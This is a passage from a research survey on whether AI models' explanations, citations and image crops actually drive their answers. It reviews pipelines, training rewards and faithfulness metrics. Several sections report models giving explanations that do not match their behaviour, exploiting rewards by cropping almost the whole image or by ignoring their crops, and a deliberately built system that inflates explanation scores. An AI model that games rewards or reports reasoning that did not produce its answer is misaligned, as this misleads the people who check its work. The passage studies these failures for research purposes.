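| EntailmentWriter | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

The staged system lost most of its accuracy in both tests, as it should. The other two lost almost none when the ProofWriter facts were removed, so they had probably not been reasoning from those facts.

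Without the facts, the staged system returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of the problems. Its accuracy was 29.5%, so it got nearly all of the remaining problems right, whereas guessing would get about half right. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the other models can infer the answer from the rules alone, and the same may be true of the staged system.

### Letting a program compute the answer

A more drastic way to hide the input is to remove the language model from the last stage. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate the question into a program with comments. An ordinary interpreter or planner then runs the program without access to the question.

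The starting example is a maths problem in which a model's answer doesn't follow from its written reasoning. John has 13 Lego sets and sells some of them for $15 each. He buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. The model's reasoning ends with a total of $200, and the model then answers that he has 0 sets left. The correct answer is 2, because he needed $165 and so sold 11 sets. This mismatch can't occur when the reasoning is a program, because running the program produces the answer.

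For the trial report from earlier sections, a very simple program might be:

```
deaths_drug = 31
deaths_placebo = 48
answer = deaths_drug < deaths_placebo
```

Swapping the two numbers changes the answer. But the translator reads the whole report, so it could also write a program with the single line `answer = True`, and the interpreter would run it. The guarantee covers only how the program produces the answer. Lyu and colleagues say they do not claim to explain how the model arrived at the program. In their main experiments, nothing ensures that the comments match the code, so someone who reads only the English comments could be checking a different calculation from the one the program runs.

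The evidence may also come from the model's memory. For example, to decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes down a density of 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre for the apple and 1 for water, and the program compares them. If either density is wrong, the program could give the wrong answer even though its calculation is correct.

With Codex, an OpenAI model now long out of date, the method was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. The relative gains ranged from 3.4% on planning tasks to 21.4% on working out family relationships.

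Later work supports the use of an external solver. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), models wrote a program or a set of logical formulas, and then either worked through it themselves or passed it to a solver. Results were much better with the solver, on average across the models.

*Logic-LM* (2023) divides logic problems between a language model and a solver in the same way, but guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation into symbols is correct. This is a stricter use of "faithful" than that of Lyu and colleagues, who count a wrong program as a faithful explanation of the wrong answer it produces.

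Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, used a similar division of labour to answer questions about companies from their public records. A small model marks exact quotations and classifies them, and fixed rules turn them into answers. The strongest answers come with a certificate listing the quotations and the rule, so anyone can rerun the rule and get the same result.

These certified answers were correct in 93% of the cases with a clear verdict. Four language models that quoted evidence alongside their answers were correct in 49–73% of such cases. The comparison favours the rule-based system because it certifies so few answers. It produced only 42 correct certified answers from 1,842 synthetic combinations of question and company.

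Rerunning a rule can show that an answer depends entirely on the evidence, but it can miss that the evidence doesn't support the answer. In one certified error, a record mentioned salary letters going to "around 400 of the team", and the rule for headcount returned 400. The company had 450 employees.

### Masking the input inside the model

Developers can also use an attention mask to build a bottleneck into a single language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a vector called a hidden state, using the hidden states of earlier tokens. The mask sets the attention scores between chosen pairs of tokens to minus infinity, so the attention weights between them are zero.

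*CASE* (2026) uses such a mask to stop the answer's tokens from drawing on the instruction. It includes a proof that

p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

where y is the answer, z is the instruction and h stands for the hidden states of the chain of thought between them.

This resembles the hard bottleneck p(y | e), but h consists of hidden states, not the text that a person reads. Like the vectors in CLARITY, these states can carry information missing from the text.

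In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) found a large gap between how well facts could be decoded from a model's explanation and how faithful the explanation was. They trained small models to read code, write an explanation and then state facts about the code, such as its running time. An extra training loss rewarded the models if a simple classifier could work out those facts from the explanation's hidden states. The classifier reached 98.6% accuracy across 12 kinds of fact.

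The explanations described programs other than the ones the model was given. For example, given selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, a model stated the correct running time in its structured output, but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass. About 18% of the explanations gave the right running time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

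This failure comes partly from the training data, because the researchers deliberately paired code with the wrong explanations. Their more useful finding is that informative hidden states do not fix bad text. Raising the weight of the extra loss from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the explanations. That loss changes the hidden states but never rewards the model for choosing the right words.

Ananthula and Kumarappan also tried masks that let the stated facts draw only on the explanation's tokens. The classifier did as well as it had without a mask. In a simpler version of the task, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 70% when it used the model's probabilities for each word instead of the hidden states. Most of the information was therefore probably passing through the hidden states, which readers cannot see.

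The hidden states can still determine the answer. On artificial data, the researchers transplanted the explanation's hidden states from one example into another. The model's claim followed the transplanted states in 73–89% of cases when it was trained with the extra loss, compared with 31% without it. The model is using evidence in a sense, but it draws on the hidden states rather than the explanation's visible text.

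Another experiment, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, restricted the classifier instead of masking the model. The classifier used only the hidden states of the evidence to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with about 84% for a classifier that also used the claim's hidden states.

The researchers then kept each claim but replaced its evidence with evidence that had a different label. The evidence-only classifier gave the new evidence's label about 46% of the time and the original label about 23% of the time. The classifier that could use the claim was more likely to give the original label. Ananthula and Kumarappan see a trade-off, since hiding the claim lowers accuracy but isolates sensitivity to the evidence.

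Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The model, GPT-2, processes text from left to right, so if the evidence came before the claim, as the paper's description suggests, the evidence-only classifier would have had no information about the claim. That alone could explain much of the lost accuracy.

A second run, with a small model trained from scratch, also fits the conclusion poorly. The classifier that used the whole sequence was 99.0% accurate and followed the swapped evidence 97.2% of the time, while the evidence-only classifier followed it 39.0% of the time. The whole sequence included a token for the label, so the near-perfect scores may come from a shortcut. Either way, this run gives no sign that showing a classifier the claim makes it ignore the evidence.

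### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, point out that neither Selection-Inference nor the program-based method came with explicit measurements of faithfulness. Their own method withholds less information from the model that answers, but they measured its faithfulness directly.

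In *factored decomposition*, a model breaks a question into sub-questions and answers each one in a fresh context, without seeing the original question or the other sub-questions. It then uses the sub-answers to answer the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks separately when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers "yes". If the user adds that they think the answer is "no", their opinion cannot influence the dates unless the sub-questions repeat it.

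The last step can still read the original question, including any such hint, so it can ignore the sub-answers. The sub-answers come from the model's memory, since the method doesn't supply a document. A reader can check that 1996 is before 2004 but has to look up the dates elsewhere.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes and answers the same kind of sub-questions in a single context. They tested one model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model was built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which newer models have long since replaced.

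| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, but accuracy was still slightly higher than when the model answered without written reasoning (79.7%). For the second row, another copy of the model inserted a mistake into one step, and the model continued from there. Answers changed about three times as often with sub-questions as with chain of thought. The model also needed more of its written reasoning to reach its usual answer when it used separate contexts.

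These results suggest that the answers depended more on the written steps. But a model that keeps its answer despite a mistake may have corrected for the mistake, and a paragraph of reasoning gives it more opportunity to do so than a list of short answers does.

The test with a wrong suggestion gives better evidence for isolating the steps, because both sub-question methods use a similar format, yet the suggestion did about three times as much damage when all the steps shared one context. We should expect some damage even with separate contexts, since the last step still includes the suggestion. The benefit may not extend to every kind of bias. The three methods hardly differed when the correct option in all the worked examples was A.

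### Highlighting the source before writing

For summaries and long answers, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, select the sources of each sentence before writing it:

1. A model copies relevant passages from the documents. Software searches for each passage and discards any that it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it is going to write.
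3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group and the sentences so far. The group becomes that sentence's citation.

Slobodkin and colleagues describe the third step as maximising the probability of the next sentence given the earlier sentences and the chosen passages, but the prompt contains the documents, with the chosen passages marked and the text cut off after the last one. The model can therefore also use the text around the marked passages, so this is soft staging rather than the hard bottleneck their description suggests.

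It seems to have done so. Human annotators judged that 109 sentences lacked full support from their citations. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as a marked passage or in the next sentence.

The researchers compared their method with ALCE, in which a model cites whole documents as it writes. Both used Google's Gemini, and people evaluated the version of the researchers' method that combined the planning and writing steps. For long answers, this version cited an average of 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for ALCE. Annotators found 94.4% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for ALCE. Its answers were as fluent as ALCE's but slightly less helpful, scoring 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness compared with 4.7.

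For summaries, citations shrank from 844 tokens to 75, but the share of fully supported sentences fell from 89.3% to 79.9%. A short citation is harder to get right than a citation of a whole document, which is likely to contain the necessary detail somewhere. This makes the improvement on long answers more impressive. The drop on summaries may be acceptable when a reader can look at the surrounding text. Checking took annotators roughly half as long as with ALCE.

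Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, argue that citations for whole sentences can still be too broad. A sentence often contains several facts, and a reader who doubts one of them has to go through the sources for all of them. Their system lets readers highlight only the words they want to check. It rewrites those words as a statement that makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", and then looks for passages that support it. If the text already has citations, the system can search within those.

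This search takes place after the text is finished, so it can establish support but not evidence use.

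## Pipelines that locate an image region, then answer

Suppose someone gives a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, a wide photo of a town square and asks for the colour of a distant umbrella. The model turns the image into a limited number of visual tokens, so a small object can lose most of its detail. A zoom-in model tries to recover it in three steps:

1. The model writes some reasoning and then four numbers, which give the edges of a box around the umbrella.
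2. Ordinary software cuts that region out of the original photo, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input.
3. The model reads the crop, then either zooms in again or answers.

The crop is the evidence, and a reader can check the umbrella's colour in it. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open systems from 2025, work this way. This is soft staging, because the software adds the crop to the model's input and keeps the full photo there too. The model can therefore crop a lamp post and still read the umbrella's colour from the full photo.

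Earlier systems also located a region before answering, but often by a more rigid procedure. SEAL (2024) ran a guided visual search, and ZoomEye explored an image as a tree of smaller and smaller regions. Visual Sketchpad prompted an existing model to use drawing and cropping tools without further training. On V* Bench, which tests perception of small details in high-resolution photos, SEAL scored 73.8% and DeepEyes 89.0%.

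*VGR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) returns to a region by retrieving stored vectors instead of cropping the image. The system divides the image into tiles, encodes each tile as a grid of vectors and stores the grids. The language model first receives a compressed version, with one vector for each four-by-four block. When the model writes a box, the software fetches the stored vectors for that region and compresses them only two by two, so the model gets four times as many vectors for the same area. As in CLARITY, though, a vector from inside the box can carry information from outside it, because the encoder processes a whole tile at once.

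### Training on boxes

The most direct way to teach a model to locate relevant image regions is to train it on examples with those regions boxed. To create this training data for VGR, a model with 72 billion parameters wrote reasoning for existing image questions and marked the regions it referred to. Filters checked the format, the answer and whether each region contained what its label described. Only 14% of the examples passed, so the researchers trained a smaller annotator on those examples, and 40% of its output passed. The final set had about 158,000 examples.

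The filters discarded wrong answers, but if an answer was only inaccurate, the pipeline replaced it with the correct one and, for open-ended questions, revised the reasoning to fit. Some training examples therefore teach the model to write reasoning fitted to a known answer.

VGR learns to reproduce this text, including the coordinates. Ordinary text training treats coordinates as symbols, so it can penalize a slightly wrong coordinate as much as a very wrong one. VGR therefore adds a loss that measures how far the predicted box is from the target and how poorly the two overlap. Removing this loss lowered accuracy on ChartQA, a chart question set, from 67.7% to 65.5%.

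The fetched vectors account for only 1.5 of the 9 points VGR gained on ChartQA. A comparable model without VGR's training data scored 58.7%, and VGR without the fetched vectors scored 66.2%. VGR with the boxes and vectors but no written reasoning scored 59.6%. Wang, Kang and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other, which is fair, but on charts most of the benefit came from learning to reason in writing. They did not test whether VGR's answers change when it receives the wrong region.

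Medicine needs experts to draw the boxes. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, had three doctors annotate about 12,000 brain scan images from people with and without dementia, which took around 2,100 hours of expert labour. Each example has four steps:

1. Boxes mark the relevant regions.
2. A short text describes the abnormalities, such as a shrunken hippocampus.
3. A standard clinical scale grades them.
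4. The diagnosis is no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

The model learns to write all four steps in order from the image and the final question. Its boxes are only coordinates in the text, and no software crops or highlights the image, so the description in step 2 can come from another part of the scan. A doctor can check each step separately, which is an advantage over a diagnosis alone. Le-Duc and colleagues properly kept the patients in the training and test sets separate, but the 1,542 test images come from only nine patients, so they are weaker evidence about accuracy than their number suggests.

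### Rewarding overlap with a marked region

Most zoom-in models also use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a formula scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. How the model learns to crop depends on what the formula rewards.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, reward crops that overlap with a marked region. Their measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Take two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50. They share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the overlap u is 1/3. Each crop then earns

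reward = R × sign(u − h) + η × ⌊max(0, u − h) / Δ⌋

The first term is R when overlap is above a threshold h and −R when it is below. The second adds a bonus η for each further increase of Δ in overlap. A separate penalty discourages repeated crops. When an attempt reaches the right answer, training also gives its accurate crops more of the credit than its poor ones.

With the threshold at h = 0.5, most early attempts earned a penalty, as the shifted box above would, and the model stopped zooming in. At h = 0.2, it earned rewards for loose boxes and produced redundant ones. The researchers settled on a threshold that starts low and rises during training. The resulting model, ViRL, answered 90.4% of V* Bench questions correctly, and 87.3% of its crops hit the marked evidence. The researchers report that DeepEyes answered 89.1% correctly, but only 57% of its crops were accurate.

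Wang, Wang and colleagues want models to "get the right answer for the right visual reason", but a model can crop accurately without basing its answer on the crop. When they removed the overlap reward, the model stopped cropping and still answered 87.6% correctly. That is nearly as accurate as ViRL, which was trained in much the same way, so at most a few points of ViRL's accuracy can depend on its crops.

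Matching an expert's box may also be the wrong target. In *Perceptual Flow Network for Visually Grounded Reasoning*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators and object detectors draw boxes as tightly as possible, while answering a question may require some of the surroundings. Their system, PFlowNet, penalises a set of boxes only if it falls outside a chosen distance from the expert's. Within that distance, the reward depends on how useful the boxes are. The model writes a caption for each box, and a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the caption's probability given the crop and given the rest of the image. The reward is higher when the first probability is large relative to the second, so "a red umbrella" scores higher than "an object in a square". A second part of the reward rises with the probability of the correct answer given the boxes and captions.

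That second part still includes the full image, as does PFlowNet's own answering stage. The caption reward links the words to the region, but the answer doesn't have to depend on either.

### Rewarding the use of the tool

Developers can avoid the cost of annotation by rewarding correct answers, proper formatting and zooming in. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded every zoom, the model zoomed more often, but its crops got no better and its answers often got worse.

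Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, think this kind of reward explains a wider problem. In their account, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner reward the model for producing a crop, whatever it contains. Early in training, the model is bad at using crops but good at reasoning in text. It can get the full reward by cropping any part of the image, ignoring the crop and answering as it would have without it. Later training then reinforces that habit.

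To find out whether finished models ignore their crops, Liu and colleagues edited the models' reasoning and had them answer again. They ran two versions of the test:

- In the visual test, the written reasoning stays the same, but a crop from the wrong place replaces the original. The new box is a randomly moved and resized version of the old one, with an overlap below a threshold such as 0.1.
- In the textual test, the crops stay the same, but GPT-4o inserts one mistake into the reasoning. It takes the mistake from one of the wrong answer options and repeats it consistently, for instance by changing every "red" to "green".

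The *visual effect* is accuracy after the visual edit minus accuracy before it, and the *textual effect* is the same difference for the textual edit. On V* Bench, showing DeepEyes the wrong crops lowered its accuracy by 1.0 percentage point (two of 191 questions), while inserting mistakes into its text lowered it by 13.1 points. For Pixel-Reasoner, the drops were 1.6 and 8.2 points. On HR-Bench, whose images have even higher resolution, neither model showed any statistically significant visual effect.

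So these models usually don't need the crop they display, which is a serious problem for treating the crop as the source of the answer. The models may still use the picture, because the full image remained available throughout and may have been enough. The unchanged text may also have already described the right object.

The comparison between the two effects is not entirely fair because the textual edit inserts an argument for a specific wrong answer, whereas the wrong crop usually just contains nothing useful. A fairer visual edit would show a green umbrella in place of the red one. Accuracy is also a coarse measure because a change from wrong to right cancels a change from right to wrong. Liu and colleagues also counted these changes separately, and the text still had more influence for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They describe the test as a diagnostic probe and do not claim strict causal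 identification.

They also used GPT-4o to judge the crops. A crop is *relevant* if it supports the model's answer, and the crops are *sufficient* if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from them and their coordinates alone. Only half of DeepEyes' reasoning traces on V* Bench had relevant crops, and 59.4% had sufficient ones. One likely reason is that its crops were too small, covering less than 1% of the image on average. Pixel-Reasoner's crops covered almost 10% but often included a lot of unrelated content.

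### Rewarding crops that are enough by themselves

To address this, Liu and colleagues reward sufficiency during training. A separate judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the question, the crops and their coordinates, but not the full image. The sufficiency reward r_s is 1 if the judge answers correctly and 0 otherwise. This method doesn't require people to draw boxes. The judge also isn't trained alongside the model, so the two can't develop a private code.

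On its own, this reward has an obvious loophole, because a crop of the whole image contains everything. A minimality reward r_m therefore divides the average number of visual tokens across all attempts at a question by the number in the current attempt. The total is

reward = r_accuracy + r_format + 0.5 × r_s × r_m

If attempts use 400 visual tokens on average, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens has r_m = 2 and adds 1 to the reward. A sufficient crop of 800 tokens adds 0.25. An insufficient crop of any size adds nothing. The researchers cap r_m at 2 so that tiny crops cannot dominate the reward.

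The table gives results on V* Bench for the cases in which each model used a crop.

| | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Model trained with the new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Crops support the model's answer | 50.0% | 26.2% | 61.3% |
| Crops are sufficient for the right answer | 59.4% | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| Visual effect (percentage points) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Textual effect (percentage points) | −13.1 | −8.2 | −17.8 |

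The crops improved. Human annotators also judged the new model's crops sufficient in 71.7% of cases, compared with 56.5% for DeepEyes and 43.7% for Pixel-Reasoner.

The evidence that the model now *uses* its crops is much weaker. The visual effect of −3.7 points amounts to seven questions out of 191. It is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the effect was not significant when the researchers replaced the crops with random noise (p = 0.07) or masked the relevant object inside them (p = 0.125). On HR-Bench, the average effects were −0.6 and −1.7 points, and neither was significant. The textual effect also grew and remained far larger. Training improved support a great deal and evidence use only a little, which makes sense because the sufficiency reward does not measure where the model's own answer came from.

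Experiments that trained the same starting model with different rewards support this diagnosis. With rewards for accuracy and format only, 28.8% of traces on V* Bench had sufficient crops. Adding Pixel-Reasoner's "curiosity" reward, which encourages visual operations, lowered this to 7.9%. Such a large drop is probably not typical, since Pixel-Reasoner itself reached 41.0%. With the sufficiency reward but no minimality reward, the model exploited the reward by cropping nearly the entire image twice per question.

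*Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards the use of evidence more directly. During training, the model processes each of its responses twice, once with the original image and once with the marked evidence masked. Words whose probabilities change a lot depend on that evidence. The model gets an extra reward if the answer is correct and its attention to the image is at least twice as high at those words as elsewhere. On seven benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 45.5 to 51.3, compared with 47.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data.

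Masking the evidence is a proper causal test, but the method rewards attention, which may not carry the information that decides the answer. Readers also have nothing to inspect, because the model gathers its evidence in the attention pattern of a special token and never outputs a box.

### When the evidence is a description

Many vision-language models explain their answers only in words, without cropping the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examines whether such explanations mention the objects that influence the answer. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, from a photo. The model answers and explains its answer for both versions, and the test compares the results.

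The score is the correlation, across thousands of image pairs, between how far the answer probabilities moved and whether either explanation mentions the object. The paper measures the shift in probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the shift is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. The score is high if explanations mention objects that affect the answer probabilities and leave out objects that don't.

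The test compared answering first with explaining first in eight open models. On multiple-choice questions about photos, the average correlation was 0.303 when the models answered first and 0.200 when they explained first. For judging whether a photo supports a sentence, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129, respectively. Every model scored higher on both tasks when it answered first.

Explanations written after the answer scored better, although they cannot have caused the answer. This gives some reason to doubt that explaining first makes explanations more faithful, but the test doesn't measure whether the answer came from the explanation. It measures whether the explanation names what mattered in the image, and a model may do that more easily once it has an answer to explain.

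Random variation may also account for part of the gap. In a control with one model, the editor processed 500 photos without removing anything. When the model explained first, its answer probabilities still shifted by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. A slight change to the image can change the written reasoning, and so the answer, for reasons unrelated to the missing object. Such shifts would lower the correlation for explain-first prompts even if the explanations were equally good.

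Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, instead check whether the descriptions are true. They made 3,000 pairs of photos that differ in an object's colour, position or presence. For pairs with several differences, they first prompt the model for the number of differences, then state its answer as fact in a second prompt that asks for a description of each one. They use GPT-4o to judge what share of the descriptions match real differences.

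The best of 12 models, GLM-4.5V, scored 92.5 out of 100 for how close its counts were, but only 58.3% of its descriptions were correct. Models apparently invent differences to match a number they have already given. Lv and colleagues call the 58.3% figure "reasoning faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures support, because it compares the descriptions with the images rather than with the process that produced the count.

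Their attention maps suggest that the model sometimes barely attends to the region that changed, and sometimes attends to the right region but describes the wrong change. If attention is a fair guide, a well-placed box would fix only the first kind of failure.

These two benchmarks and the crop-swapping study all find a gap between the evidence a model presents and what the image contains or what influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues found that answers follow the written reasoning closely, while the counterfactual tests found that the reasoning often fails to track the objects that matter. Both findings can be true if the image affects the reasoning in ways the reasoning doesn't mention.

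### What an answer from the crop alone would lose

With a hard bottleneck, the model would see only the crop, so swapping the crop should matter far more. Li and colleagues tried this with several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL by replacing V* Bench images with crops. They started with the expert's exact box and expanded it in steps to the full image. The exact box was not the most helpful crop, which they attribute to "tunnel vision": a tight crop removes context that the model needs. They also found that the best crop size varied by question.

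VGR and PFlowNet enlarge the boxes in their training data to include some of the surrounding scene. A tight crop of a red patch might show an umbrella, an awning or a coat, and telling which requires a wider view.

Crops are less likely to contain enough information to answer questions about spatial relations. Liu and colleagues' sufficiency measure is in effect a hard bottleneck, with GPT-4o answering from the crops alone. On V* Bench, the crops from their best model were sufficient for 89.6% of questions about a single object, but for 55.3% of questions about where two objects are relative to each other. Human annotators judged the crops sufficient for 38.2% of these spatial questions. The model that produced the crops answered 86.8% of them correctly when it could see the full image. On the highest-resolution images in HR-Bench, the crops were sufficient for 65.0% of single-object questions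 and 24.2% of questions about several objects.

Giving the answerer one crop per object, along with the coordinates, would avoid some of this loss. The coordinates would show that the umbrella is to the left of the fountain. But they only give positions in the picture, and whether the umbrella is *behind* the fountain may depend on what lies between the two objects.

Questions about counts or absence are harder still, because the smallest sufficient evidence is close to the entire image. A crop with two umbrellas supports "at least two", but "exactly two" also requires that there are no others elsewhere in the photo. Similarly, no small crop can support "there is no dog in the square". A bottleneck would therefore either produce wrong answers or hide almost nothing. The selector could instead pass on its own count, but then the reader would have to trust a number the selector got from the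 whole photo.

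## Testing whether an answer came from its cited evidence

A reader can tell from the evidence whether it supports the answer, but not whether the system used it. Researchers have devised several scores intended to measure support, use, or both. This section covers them roughly in order of how much they reveal about use, starting with two that reveal nothing about it.

### Agreement with human-marked evidence

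The simplest score counts the words that a selector and a human annotator both chose. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets with human-marked evidence and proposed standard scores for them. Suppose an annotator marks 10 words and the selector picks 8, of which 7 are the same. Precision is 7/8, recall is 7/10, and the word-level score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.78

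A second score measures whether the selector found a whole phrase. It uses intersection over union, as in the previous section, but on words instead of image boxes. The phrase counts as found here because the result, 7/11 = 0.64, is above the threshold of 0.5.

Agreement with human-marked evidence does not show whether a model used the evidence it cited, because the model may rely on different words from those people find convincing. When DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' method without evidence labels, its answers scored 0.920 on film reviews, but its F1 for finding the whole phrases people had marked was only 0.012. The answering model saw only the selected words, so it must have used some of them despite the low agreement. A system can also learn to highlight what people highlight while taking its answer from somewhere else, so high agreement does not show that it used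 the cited evidence.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked language models to name the words that mattered most for a label. On FEVER, the words named by three small open models matched annotators' choices less well than randomly chosen words did, with F1 scores of 21 to 29 out of 100, compared with 34 for the random words. GPT-4 Turbo scored 43. All these models are now old, but such scores are still hard to interpret without a random baseline.

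### Entailment checks

An entailment checker is a model that estimates the probability that one text implies another. For a claim c with passages d₁ to dₖ, a common score is

support(c) = the largest of P(dⱼ implies c)

In the trial report from earlier sections, the claim might be that the drug reduced deaths by day 30. If the checker gives sentence 2 a probability of 0.03 and sentence 3 a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.95 and the claim passes.

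Like any check that uses only the evidence and the answer, this one can measure whether the evidence supports the answer, but not whether the answer came from it. The score would still be 0.95 if the answerer had got the drug from its training data and cited sentence 3 afterwards.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Testing whether a model used its cited evidence requires changing the input. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores based on deleting parts of it. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the full input, m(e) the probability given only the evidence, and m(x without e) the probability given the input with the evidence removed.

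sufficiency = m(x) − m(e)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without e)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 on the full report, 0.85 on sentence 3 alone and 0.40 on the other four sentences. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Confusingly, good evidence has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness under these definitions. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

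A model that answers from memory gets a perfect sufficiency score. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 whatever it reads, sufficiency is 0 whether the cited evidence is sentence 3 or sentence 4, which is about side effects. Comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a sign that the model didn't use the evidence. But comprehensiveness can also be 0 if the report states the death counts twice, because deleting one copy changes nothing.

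Deletion also produces texts unlike the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a model's response to such texts depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values of its weights. A drop in probability may therefore occur because the remaining text is unusual, not because the deleted text was important.

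Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly this can go. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a complete text, the evidence alone or the text with its evidence removed. For complete texts, their system returned the original model's output. For evidence alone, it reported full confidence in the original answer, and for the remainder, none. Comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although every prediction on a complete review stayed the same and so did the evidence. With randomly chosen words as evidence, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65. (They inflated scores on EVAL-X too, with selectors that encode the label.)

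Such a system would have to be built deliberately. But if two systems can behave identically on every real review and get such different scores, the scores depend heavily on behaviour that no user will see.

In a hard bottleneck, the answerer always works from fragments, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the scores then have little left to measure, because the answerer never had the rest of the report and removing it cannot change the answer. DeYoung and colleagues called such systems inherently faithful and reported only their agreement with people, which doesn't test whether the answerer is answering from memory.

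### Predicting what the model will do next

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. In the leakage-adjusted version described earlier, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation accompanies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the observer predicts the model's answer to a different question, so the explanation can't give that answer away just by stating the one it accompanies.

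One of their tasks is to judge whether a patient has heart disease. A model answers and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge another patient from the same dataset, whose record differs in at most two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

normalised gain = (A with − A without) / (1 − A without)

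If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. The explanation has removed 30% of the observer's errors.

Across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of observers' prediction errors on 7,000 pairs of questions. The test uses real records, so it avoids the strange fragments that deletion creates. It also exposed some explanations that didn't match the model's behavior. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the men and women switched places. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction.

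Any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, but the borrowed explanations still removed 28% to 33% of errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own, and a borrowed explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Most of the reduction in errors therefore comes from reasoning that different models share.

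The experiment also randomly varied whether the model explained before or after answering, so it doesn't show whether explaining first helps. The score is an average, so a hospital could use it to compare two systems but not to decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

### Editing the evidence

The most direct test changes what the evidence says and checks whether the answer changes to match. The crop swaps described in the previous section are a crude version, since a wrong crop usually points to no particular answer. A better edit has a known consequence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer, such as adding up the marks on a grading sheet. If a student's marks are 2, 1 and 0, the total is 3. Change the last mark to 2, and a model that uses the sheet should now answer 5. The score is

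evidence use = edits followed by the predicted answer / all edits

If 60 of 100 edits produce the predicted total, the score is 60%. An answer of 4 would be a change but would not count toward the score. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) requires the same criterion, because an edit can disturb a model, which may then give a new answer that doesn't follow from the edit.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for such tests. *RFEval* (2026) altered the reasoning of twelve open models and found that 49.7% of outputs failed a test of faithfulness. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to how often it passed. Most failures occurred because the reasoning and the answer took different positions.

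### Planting words to move a citation

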